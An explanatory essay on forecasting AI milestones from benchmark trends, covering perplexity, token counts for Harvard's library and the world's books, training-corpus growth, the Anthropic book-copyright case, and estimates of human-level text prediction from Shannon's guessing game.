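# Forecasting library-scale training and language competence from the pace of benchmark progress

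## Text prediction, benchmarks and the two questions a forecaster asks

Benchmark extrapolation is a way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster collects the scores of successive systems on a fixed test, fits a curve to them, and reads off the date when the curve should reach a chosen score. Forecasters have used this method to help date two milestones: training a neural network on as much text as a great library holds, and building one that is competent with language in general. Both concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, and judging a forecast about them requires knowing how these models learn and how researchers score them.

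### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

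The model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, and pass on the results. In a stage of training called pretraining, the network processes a corpus, or body of text. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next word. The training program compares these with the actual next word, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. Because the correct word is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and developers can use any text they can collect.

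Learning to predict text can teach a network more than word order. Jurafsky and Martin give the unfinished sentences "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". A network that regularly assigns high probability to the right endings must encode, in some form, a little arithmetic and literary history. Skill at prediction might therefore serve as a measure of skill with language.

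Pretraining alone leaves a network rather unhelpful, though. The same textbook gives the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess at what comes next in a list of requests, but it is useless as an answer. Developers therefore train the network further on instructions paired with good responses, then on people's choices between rival responses, and finally on problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

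Language models predict tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, that software cuts from the text. Common English words are mostly one token each, but a 12-word German title by Einstein that Jurafsky and Martin tokenized comes to 27 tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word. Comparing a library with a training run requires such a rate, because libraries count books and laboratories report tokens.

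Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a training run. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule for estimating it. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, so 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

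C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Many recent models route each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only those active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

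### Scoring a prediction

Suppose that someone tosses a coin over and over, and that before each toss a model states its probability for heads. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to that outcome. With a fair coin the best model gives one half every time. Either result then has a surprise of −log₂(0.5) = 1, so a fair coin costs 1 bit a toss. Now take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and a model that has the odds right. Heads costs only 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, and the average is

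0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits a toss.

This average surprise is the prediction error, which technical papers call cross-entropy or simply loss. Lower is better. In the long run no model can get below 0.469 bits a toss on the biased coin, because the tosses themselves are that uncertain. A model that treats the biased coin as fair has a loss of 1 bit a toss. Overconfidence also raises the loss. A model that puts heads at 99% averages about 0.68 bits, because each of the rare tails carries 6.6 bits of surprise.

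Prediction error therefore has two parts, the unpredictability of the source, which no training removes, and the model's own mistakes. For English text, the first part is the entropy of English, the error a perfect predictor would still make. Nobody knows its exact value, though the mathematician Claude Shannon published estimates as early as 1951.

Perplexity restates the same quantity as a number of choices. It is 2 raised to the power of the prediction error in bits. The fair coin has a perplexity of 2, as one would hope, and the biased coin has 2^0.469, or about 1.38. (Some papers, that of Kaplan and colleagues among them, use natural logarithms and give the error in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

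Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so researchers compute the average over a test text that they have kept out of training. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a toy language of three colour words. If a model gives each colour a probability of one third, its perplexity on any text is 3. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns the test text "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096. Its perplexity is the inverse of the fifth root of that probability, which is 1.89. Three words are still possible at every step, but the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among fewer than two equally likely words.

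The same chapter gives a real example using three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962 on held-out articles. Using the preceding word lowered this to 170, and using the two preceding words lowered it to 109. In bits, those scores are 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8. The choice of unit affects how a trend looks. The last step cuts perplexity by more than a third but prediction error in bits by less than a tenth, and a trend that is straight in one unit is curved in the other.

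Comparisons also need to account for the unit of text each model predicts. *N-gram Language Models* warns that two perplexities are comparable only if the models use identical vocabularies. At 1.4 tokens per word, a model with a perplexity of 20 per token has a perplexity of about 69 per word for the same predictions. Scores in bits per character or per byte avoid this problem because the number of characters or bytes in a text does not depend on how it is split into tokens.

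### Pass marks and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It can be a stretch of newspaper text scored by perplexity, or an exam. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used exam for language models, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law and computer science. One question describes a man with a painful shoulder and lists four muscles as possible causes. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

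On a multiple-choice exam with four options, random guessing earns about 25% and the maximum score is 100%. Human test-takers can be placed on the same scale, so it is natural to ask when a model will match them. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, a state called saturation.

Prediction error has no such landmarks. It falls towards a minimum whose value is uncertain, and nothing along the way marks the point at which a model commands the language. A perplexity of 109 on the *Wall Street Journal* is better than 170, but neither is a pass or a fail. A forecaster who wants a pass mark has to set it using other evidence, for example by measuring how well people predict text.

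Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training text, can affect both sorts of score. Jurafsky and Martin note that because developers train models on text from the web, where many tests are available, the training text may include the questions, and the score will then overstate the model's ability.

### The library and the capable adult

Library-scale training means training on at least as many tokens as a large research library's books contain, whether or not the text comes from books. It is an input milestone that depends on text, machines and money, so a developer with enough of all three can schedule it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an example. The developers started with 480 Nvidia B200 processors, three months and a target of 20 trillion training tokens, and they chose a network of roughly 100 billion parameters, with 10 billion active, to fit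 those figures. By the formula above, such a run takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 320 trillion per second from each processor for ninety days.

Even this simple count is somewhat ambiguous. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a run on 45 trillion tokens. About an eighth of them come from material that mixes text with images, which leaves some 39 trillion tokens of text alone. Developers may also train on the same document more than once, so a run can process more tokens than its corpus contains.

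General language competence is the ability to understand and produce language across subjects and situations about as well as a capable adult. It is an output milestone, so developers cannot simply buy it, and someone has to examine the finished system to judge whether it has been reached.

A forecaster could easily name the correct year for library-scale training and be wrong to expect language competence to arrive with it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model with 6 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens, and a large model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion. Both models pass any threshold up to 10 trillion tokens. But the large one took about 22 times as much training compute by the formula, and the token counts give no reason to expect the two to be equally competent in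 language.

Language competence might in principle arrive with a modest corpus, before anyone has trained on a library's worth of text, because better methods get more out of the same inputs. A forecaster could therefore date competence correctly and still be wrong to assume that library-scale training must come first. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) counts one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. In *EMO* (2026), a model with a few changes to the network's design, trained on 1 trillion tokens, consistently outperformed an earlier model, OLMoE, trained on 5 trillion tokens of the same data. In its own evaluation, DeepSeek likewise rates the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as comparable to that of its larger predecessor in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters.

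### From a score to a date

To get from a series of benchmark scores to a date for a milestone, a forecaster has to accept four premises:

1. The milestone can be written as a value on a measured scale.
2. Scores on that scale change regularly, either with time or with inputs such as text and training compute.
3. The regularity, and the growth of the inputs, last until scores reach the value.
4. Reaching the value means having the competence.

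Premises 1 and 4 are true by definition for library-scale training, because the scale is measured in tokens and the milestone is reaching a given number of them. Forecasting it therefore only requires projecting trends in text, machines and money. A forecast of general language competence depends on all four premises, and each can fail even if the others hold.

Premise 1 depends on an unstated choice of threshold. Two forecasters with the same data and fitted curve will predict different dates if one sets the threshold at the level of the average test-taker and the other at the level of an expert, and they cannot determine from the data which threshold is right.

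The best-known support for premise 2 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error falls along smooth curves as parameters, data or training compute grow. With enough text, doubling the parameters reduces the error by about 5%. These curves relate error to inputs, so error falls regularly over time only if developers enlarge their inputs, and improve their methods, at a steady pace.

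Premise 3 demands a lot, because at 5% per doubling, halving the error through parameters alone would take about 13 doublings, or some 9,000 times as many parameters. Even if the law held perfectly, the money or the text could run out before a model reached the required score. The law also cannot hold for ever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of their curves bending at the upper end, but they noted that the curves must flatten before the error reaches zero, because part of language is unpredictable.

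Premise 4 rests on interpretation rather than measurement. According to *N-gram Language Models*, better perplexity usually goes along with better performance on real tasks such as translation, but does not guarantee it, so researchers should confirm the gain on the task itself whenever they can. Exam scores have a related weakness. Jurafsky and Martin cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers who tune a system to a score may improve incidental features that raise the score without bringing the system closer to the real aim.

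Premise 4 also makes the chosen value sufficient for competence but not necessary, so competence could come earlier. A person can command English without being able to state good probabilities for the next word, and a machine might likewise write and converse competently before its prediction error reaches the chosen value. The date when the curve crosses that value is therefore the latest date for competence, and a forecaster who presents it as the expected date assumes more than the four premises contain.

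## How much text a library holds, and when training runs reached that size

Library-scale training is easier to date than language competence, because it only requires comparing the number of tokens in a library with the number in a training run. The library count can come from Harvard Library, which began scanning its books with Google in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) retrieved the files and measured the text.

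Google's list of the collection has 1,075,899 volumes in more than 250 languages. The team obtained 394 million scanned pages, which Google had already converted to text with optical character recognition (OCR). The text comes to 248.3 billion tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, or about 231,000 per volume and 630 per page.

Other tokenizers split the same text into more tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer produces 268 billion, GPT-4's produces 276 billion, and the one for Mistral's Mixtral produces 312 billion, a quarter more than GPT-4o's. The average per volume includes 71,335 volumes with little or no text, nearly all of which the team could not download. Without these, the average is about 247,000 tokens.

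The scans cover only part of Harvard's library, which holds roughly 20 million volumes, about twenty times as many as Google's list. At the same number of tokens per volume, the whole library would contain about 4.6 trillion tokens. A million volumes would make a respectable university library, so 250 billion tokens is a fair threshold for library-scale training and 4.6 trillion is a strict one.

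### What scanning errors and duplicates remove

Raw scans contain page numbers in the middle of sentences, words broken at line ends, and pages scanned twice. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) cleaned the 983,004 public-domain volumes, which reduced the total by 10%, from 242 billion tokens to 217 billion.

The amount of text fell much less than the token count. It went from 828 billion characters to 802 billion, a drop of 3%, mainly because the team moved title pages, indexes and similar matter out of the main text. The rest of the drop in tokens probably comes from repairs to words split across lines. A tokenizer uses more tokens for "informa-" and "tion" on separate lines than for "information", and the team's program repaired 2.3 billion such breaks. If tokens had fallen only in proportion to characters, about 234 billion would have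 remained, which suggests that around two thirds of the apparent loss is the same text in fewer tokens. This split is rough because page numbers and indexes use more tokens per character than ordinary prose.

Duplicates are also a modest problem. The program deleted 1.98 million repeated page scans, about 0.5% of all pages. It then searched the whole collection for paragraphs that recur because of reprinting or quotation, and found 72.9 million surplus copies among 1.39 billion paragraphs. The team deleted one kind, a notice about library fines that appeared some 40,000 times. It only marked the others, so the 217 billion tokens still include them. Removing them all would cut the total by about another 5%, to about 206 billion tokens.

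Misread characters remain too, because the team did not rerun OCR on any volume. Cargnelutti and colleagues found averages of about 88 out of 100 on two automatic quality scores, which suggests that most of the text is legible. Tables fare worst, because the software often puts every cell on its own line. Some of the most frequent "paragraphs" in the collection contain only "do. do. do.", a repetition of the old abbreviation for ditto.

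This cleaning reduces the public-domain volumes by 15%, from 242 billion tokens to about 206 billion. The choice of tokenizer changes the count more, but neither would move the date of a milestone by much when training runs grow several-fold within a few years.

### From one library to all books

In August 2010 Google put the number of books in the world at 129,864,880 (Taycher, 2010, *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*). Taycher explained that Google counted different editions of *Hamlet* as different books because it wanted to scan each foreword and commentary.

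The count started from the catalogue records of libraries and booksellers, which Google's software grouped into clusters, one for each edition. beSpacific's *Google Algorithm Estimates Number of World's Books to be Around 129,864,880* reproduces the next steps. Google removed microforms, recordings, videos, maps and other items that are not books, which left about 146 million printed and bound items. Removing serials, such as periodicals, brought the number down to its final value. Multiplying by Harvard's average gives

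129,864,880 × 230,783 ≈ 30 trillion tokens.

This assumes that the world's books are as long as Harvard's, and they may well be shorter. About 60% of the volumes on Harvard's list are dated between 1820 and 1920, and a third have no usable date. The collection also includes bound periodicals, which Google left out of its count. BookCorpus, a set of unpublished books that researchers collected from the web in 2015, is a more recent comparison. It has 11,038 books and 985 million words, or about 89,000 words a book. Kaplan and colleagues found 1.4 tokens per word in web text. At that rate, a book of this length has about 125,000 tokens, and 130 million such books would have about 16 trillion tokens.

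A world total also depends on the mix of languages and on how efficiently the tokenizer encodes each one. About half of Harvard's volumes are in English, and GPT-4o's tokenizer needs more tokens per word for German, French or Italian. With Mixtral's tokenizer and the average length of Harvard's volumes, all books would come to 38 trillion tokens. The plausible range is about 16 to 38 trillion, and 30 trillion is in the upper half.

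These totals count editions, which often repeat the same text. According to History of Information, Google counted the hardcover and paperback of one text as two books, although it counted several pamphlets in one binding as a single book. In *Cleaning Dirty Books*, Kim, Pethe and colleagues (2021) worked with 96,635 texts from HathiTrust, a shared digital library, and 19,347 from Project Gutenberg. They identified 17,136 books with more than one scan, which together accounted for 58,808 scans. The amount of distinct text in the world's books must be well below the total for all editions, but nobody has measured the difference. Books published since 2010 add to the amount of distinct text.

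### The growth of training corpora

For years, researchers trained and tested language models on the Penn Treebank, whose standard part is about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. At 1.4 tokens a word, it would fill six of Harvard's volumes. In 2013 researchers at Google released the One Billion Word Benchmark, with about 0.8 billion words of news for training. In June 2018 OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, pretrained only on BookCorpus, a set of books similar in size to the benchmark's training text. Those books amounted to well under 1% of Harvard's scanned collection.

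Google was already working on a much larger scale. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (January 2017), Shazeer and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion words from the company's internal news archive, which in tokens is more than half of Harvard's scanned collection. They wrote, three years before GPT-3, that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and that more hardware should make it possible. A trillion words is about 1.4 trillion tokens, more than five times the size of Harvard's scanned collection.

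Google had already handled that much text in 2007, though not with neural networks. Brants and colleagues at the company built machine translation models from up to 2 trillion tokens by counting how often short sequences of words occur. Counting takes little compute because the program doesn't have to adjust parameters repeatedly. DeepMind, Google's sister company, reached a trillion words with a neural network in March 2022. Its model Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

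The table gives each corpus or training run in Harvard volumes of 230,783 tokens.

| Year | Corpus or training run | Size | Harvard volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Penn Treebank | 1 million words | 6 |
| 2013 | One Billion Word Benchmark | 0.8 billion words | 4,900 |
| 2017 | Google's news archive | 100 billion words | 610,000 |
| 2018 | GPT-1, on BookCorpus | about 1 billion words | 6,000 |
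| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | 1.3 million |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion tokens | 6.1 million |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | over 15 trillion tokens | 65 million |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | 156 million |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, text only | about 39 trillion tokens | 169 million |

### When a training run first matched a library

If any kind of text counts, GPT-3 is the natural candidate for the first library-scale training run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described it in May 2020 and reported that OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, more than the 248 billion in Harvard's collection. Some of those tokens were repeats, because OpenAI sampled unevenly from a corpus of about 500 billion, using less than half of the web pages but going through Wikipedia more than three times. Based on the published sampling rates, GPT-3 was trained on only about 240 billion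 different tokens, slightly fewer than Harvard's collection contains.

Measured in characters, GPT-3's training text was larger than the Harvard collection. GPT-3 used the same tokenizer as Kaplan and colleagues, whose 96 gigabytes of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 4.2 characters a token. Harvard's scans, with their many languages and broken words, average 3.4 characters a token under GPT-4o's tokenizer. GPT-3 was therefore trained on about a trillion characters, not counting repeated text, while the Harvard collection holds some 850 billion.

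If repeated text counts, a date in 2019 is defensible. In July of that year, Facebook published RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Its longest training run took 500,000 steps, each on about 8,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, or about 2 trillion tokens in total. The training data was only 160 gigabytes of text, less than a fifth of Harvard's, and the model went through it about fifty times. RoBERTa meets the definition of library-scale training because the definition counts tokens processed, but it is a weak case because its data contained far less distinct text than a large library.

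Training runs passed the larger library estimates later. Google's Gemma, trained on 6 trillion tokens, passed the estimate for all 20 million of Harvard's volumes in February 2024. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, more than the 30 trillion estimated for all the world's books. Earlier models had generated part of Qwen3's training text. The same month, Meta announced a total of more than 30 trillion tokens for its Llama 4 models, but that total included images and video. Under Mixtral's tokenizer, the estimate for all books is 38 trillion tokens, and only the 39 trillion text tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 2026, would exceed that.

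These dates cover only training runs whose size was disclosed. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4's training corpus in March 2023, and other leading laboratories have also withheld similar figures, so an undisclosed run may have passed the larger thresholds earlier.

### The compute that a library requires

Token counts leave out the size of the network that does the reading. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, with N parameters and D tokens, puts both into one number. A common rule of thumb allots 20 training tokens to each parameter. With N = D/20, the formula becomes

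C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D².

Harvard's 250 billion tokens then call for a network of 12.5 billion parameters, and training takes

6 × 12.5 billion × 250 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

For the 30 trillion tokens of all books, the network has 1.5 trillion parameters, and the total is

6 × 1.5 trillion × 30 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

Training on 120 times as much text takes 14,400 (120 squared) times as much compute, because the network grows in proportion to the text.

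Google's T5 had passed the lower figure by October 2019. The GPT-3 paper lists its training at 3.3 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, about 17 times what the Harvard example requires, because OpenAI trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Training runs took five more years to reach the higher figure. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's own figure, about a seventh of the amount for all books. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The Grok 4 estimate exceeds the amount for all books, but it overstates the compute xAI used to train the model on text, because a large part went into practice on problems with checkable answers.

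Developers can also pass a token threshold with much less compute. The largest Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters. Training it on 36 trillion tokens works out to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the compute needed to train on all books at 20 tokens per parameter. A forecaster in 2019 who projected only compute and assumed the 20-to-1 ratio would have had no reason to expect such a run.

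### When developers had the books themselves

Most of the tokens in these runs came from the web. Developers seldom say which books they used, so it is hard to tell when a network trained on the actual books of a library. GPT-3's corpus had two collections of books totaling 67 billion tokens, equivalent to about 290,000 Harvard volumes. OpenAI did not disclose where the books came from.

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for copying their books. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company assembled a library. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a pirated set of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million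 more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

Anthropic later began buying and scanning print books. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships of Google's scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. A planning document called this Project Panama. It cost tens of millions of dollars within about a year, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026).

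From June 2021, Anthropic held several times as many copies of books as there were volumes in Harvard's scanned collection. Many were duplicates; the two big pirate libraries together had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. But even if every title had appeared five times, seven million copies would have made 1.4 million titles, still more than the number of volumes on Harvard's list.

Anthropic may not have trained any single model on all the books it held. The court found that engineers picked sets and subsets for each model, compared the results, and changed the selection. For example, they trained two models on different subsets of the scanned print books, each only a fraction of the whole. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes, but took it back before the ruling. The order therefore dates Anthropic's possession of the books to June 2021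 but does not establish when, or whether, a single Claude model was trained on a million books.

The ruling also affects how developers can get books in future. Judge William Alsup called training on the authors' books "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. He held that scanning purchased books to replace the paper copies was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, points out that the court did not decide whether a developer may pirate a book solely to train on it.

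Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), of 20 July 2026, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. The number of works is far below seven million because the class includes only books with a standard book number or its Amazon equivalent and a timely US copyright registration, so it gives little indication of how many different books the company had. The settlement ends claims over past copying and training, but not claims over what the models write or over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

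Buying and scanning millions of second-hand books for tens of millions of dollars works out at roughly ten dollars a book, compared with $3,000 for a pirated one. In Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), the company's deputy general counsel stressed the earlier ruling's finding that training on books is fair use, which favours developers.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement. Some authors, including the novelists Tobias Wolff and Chang-rae Lee, rejected it and sued separately. In their case, Cruz v. Anthropic, they seek up to $150,000 a work and an order barring the company from training on their books. According to Infobae's *Escritores de Stanford demandaron a Anthropic por usar sus libros pirateados* (2026), no court had ruled on the case by late October 2026.

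Small models whose makers disclose their sources show more clearly what training on a library's own books involves. Lowry-Duda and colleagues list several that use the Harvard scans. TypewriterLM, with 7.2 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Harvard supplied 97.7% of them, which is about a fifth of its scanned collection. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, slightly more than Harvard's total. Since only about half of the Harvard text is in English, much of that corpus must come from other sources, which may not all be books. One pass through it would take 2.0 × 10²² operations, close to the worked figure for Harvard's collection and less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

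## What score would count as human-level text prediction

Premise 1 requires a forecaster to express general language competence as a score, and the obvious choice is a human's score. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney equated predicting text as well as a human with solving artificial intelligence.

People have used "human level" for three quantities. One is the entropy of the text, which is the error that a perfect predictor would still make. Another is people's error when they guess what comes next. The third is the error of a model whose writing readers mistake for a person's. A forecaster who confuses these can get the target perplexity wrong by a factor of ten.

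### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar text one character at a time. Each character is one of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The player keeps guessing until they get the right symbol, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 symbols that began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the player got 79 right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight. The first "r" of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the "v" took 17, but the last four letters took only one or two each.

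Shannon then imagined an identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from the list of numbers alone. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the text, and their average surprise, calculated from how often each number occurs, is an upper bound on the text's entropy.

The game also gives a lower bound. Suppose that a player needs one guess for 80% of characters and two guesses for the other 20%. Two quite different texts could produce this record:

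- Every character is a choice between two candidates with odds of 80 to 20. The entropy is 0.72 bits per character.
- 60% of characters are certain, and the other 40% are an even choice between two candidates. Half of the even choices come out right at the first guess, which again makes 80%. The entropy is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits per character.

The number of guesses cannot distinguish these cases because, as Mahoney explains, many different sets of probabilities lead to the same ranking of guesses. If q₁ is the share of characters that the player guesses at the first attempt, q₂ the share at the second, and so on, the two bounds are

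upper = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, lower = Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

For his main experiment, Shannon took 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. When the player knew the 14 preceding characters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per character. In a similar test with 100 known characters, the player guessed 80 out of 100 correctly on the first attempt, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3.

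Shannon warned of considerable sampling error in these figures. The formula for the lower bound also assumes an ideal player who always guesses in order of probability, which no human does. He argued from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to make up for this. Mahoney later ran the game on computer models whose entropy he knew, and concluded that the true entropy of English is 1.1 bits or less.

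Both bounds describe the text, even though they come from a person's guesses. To measure the person's own prediction error, the experimenter needs the probabilities that person assigns to each possible next character. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that a player of Shannon's game tries to name the right character, whereas a language model estimates how likely each character is.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, obtained probabilities by having people bet. A player divides his capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right one pays 27 to 1. Someone who spreads the money evenly neither gains nor loses, which corresponds to an error of log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character. Each doubling of the capital per character lowers the error by one bit. The best of twelve players reached 1.29 bits, and pooling all twelve players' bets lowered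 the error to 1.25. Mahoney objects that the procedure is tedious and that people tend to set some probabilities too high, so these figures may understate what the players knew.

Such results also depend on the players' patience. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) describes a repeat of Shannon's game with volunteers, mostly recruited over Telegram. The organisers gave each player 70 characters to start from, so that fewer would give up early, and added a short delay after each guess to stop people from mashing buttons.

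### From characters to words

Most language benchmarks of the 2010s reported perplexity per word, so forecasters had to convert between that and bits per character. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space. Multiplying the bits per character by 5.5 gives the bits per word, and raising 2 to that number gives the perplexity.

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of Gap Between Current Language Models and Human Performance*, did this for the lower bound:

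2^(0.648 × 5.5) = 2^3.564 ≈ 11.8.

They credit the 0.648 to Shannon, but his paper gives only 0.6, which would make the perplexity 9.8. The exponent magnifies small differences like this one, and it magnifies the gap between the lower and upper bounds much more.

| Estimate | Bits per character | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| The same bound as Shen and colleagues give it | 0.648 | 11.8 |
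| Mahoney, highest likely value | 1.1 | 66 |
| Cover and King, all players pooled | 1.25 | 117 |
| Cover and King, best player | 1.29 | 137 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 142 |

Shannon's bounds differ by a factor of about two in bits but 14 in perplexity. Assuming six characters a word instead of 5.5 also raises the perplexity of 11.8 to 14.8. Shannon's text had no punctuation or capital letters, which newspaper benchmarks often keep, so the conversion is only approximate.

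Shen and colleagues' figure of 11.8 is a lower bound on the uncertainty of the text, although they call it a lower bound on human-level perplexity. The best human bettor's perplexity was more than ten times higher.

### When a model's sentences pass for human

Shen and colleagues at Saarland University wanted to know how far language models were from human performance. They doubted that anyone could measure human perplexity directly, so they tested how convincingly models write.

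They trained 24 models on newspaper text from the One Billion Word Benchmark. The simplest used only the two preceding words to predict the next, and the most advanced were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading type of neural language model at the time. They then gave each model the first eight words of 400 sentences kept out of training. To complete each sentence, the model repeatedly added the word it assigned the highest probability, until it produced an end mark or reached 50 words.

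One newspaper sentence began "Wednesday was the first day at school for" and continued with quadruplets, including Sarah, Peter and Lucy. The simplest model repeated itself, producing "the first time in the first time in the", while an LSTM produced "the school's president, who has been".

On a crowdsourcing site, 288 native English speakers rated the endings as clearly human, slightly human, slightly unhuman or clearly unhuman. At least three people rated each sentence, and the most common rating counted. The frequency of the middle ratings varied little between models, so the team defined a model's score as the number of "clearly human" sentences divided by the number of "clearly unhuman" ones.

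The scores rose as perplexity fell. The simplest model had a perplexity of 112 when trained on the full corpus, and scored 0.16. The best LSTM had a perplexity of 33.6 and scored 3.51. The original newspaper sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores, with perplexity on a logarithmic scale, and extended it to 7.95, which it reached at a perplexity of 12.

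The curve fits the models well, with an adjusted R² of 0.953, meaning it accounts for about 95% of the variation in their scores after a penalty for its flexibility. But the data cover only perplexities from 303 to 33.6. Reaching 12 requires extending the curve another 1.5 bits per word, almost half the range of the data. The curve predicts that the score more than doubles over that stretch, but there are no data there to test the prediction.

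Scores are most erratic among the models nearest to human level. An LSTM with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while one with a worse perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91. The estimate of human-level perplexity also depends on where the trend line starts. A straight line from the smallest LSTM through the best one reaches the human score at a perplexity of about 9. Starting from an older type of network, with a perplexity of 45.7, gives about 13. The figure of 12 is plausible on these data, but so are nearby values.

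The target of 7.95 is shaky. It means that readers judged about eight newspaper sentences clearly human for every one they judged clearly unhuman. They can have judged at most 44 of the 400 real sentences clearly unhuman, and moving ten of those to "clearly human" would have raised the score above 10. If they had rejected none, the ratio would have been infinite and no perplexity could have matched it. Shen and colleagues blame the rejections on unusual sentences, technical terms and faulty text processing. They conclude that real human performance should be higher than 7.95 and that their estimate is only a minimum requirement for a perfect model.

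Shen and colleagues found it interesting that 12 is so close to the 11.8 they had derived from Shannon. The agreement is weak support because they used the bottom of a range from about 10 to 142, and because the two numbers measure different things. Shannon's is a bound on how predictable a text is to a perfect predictor, while theirs is the perplexity at which a model's sentences might fool readers.

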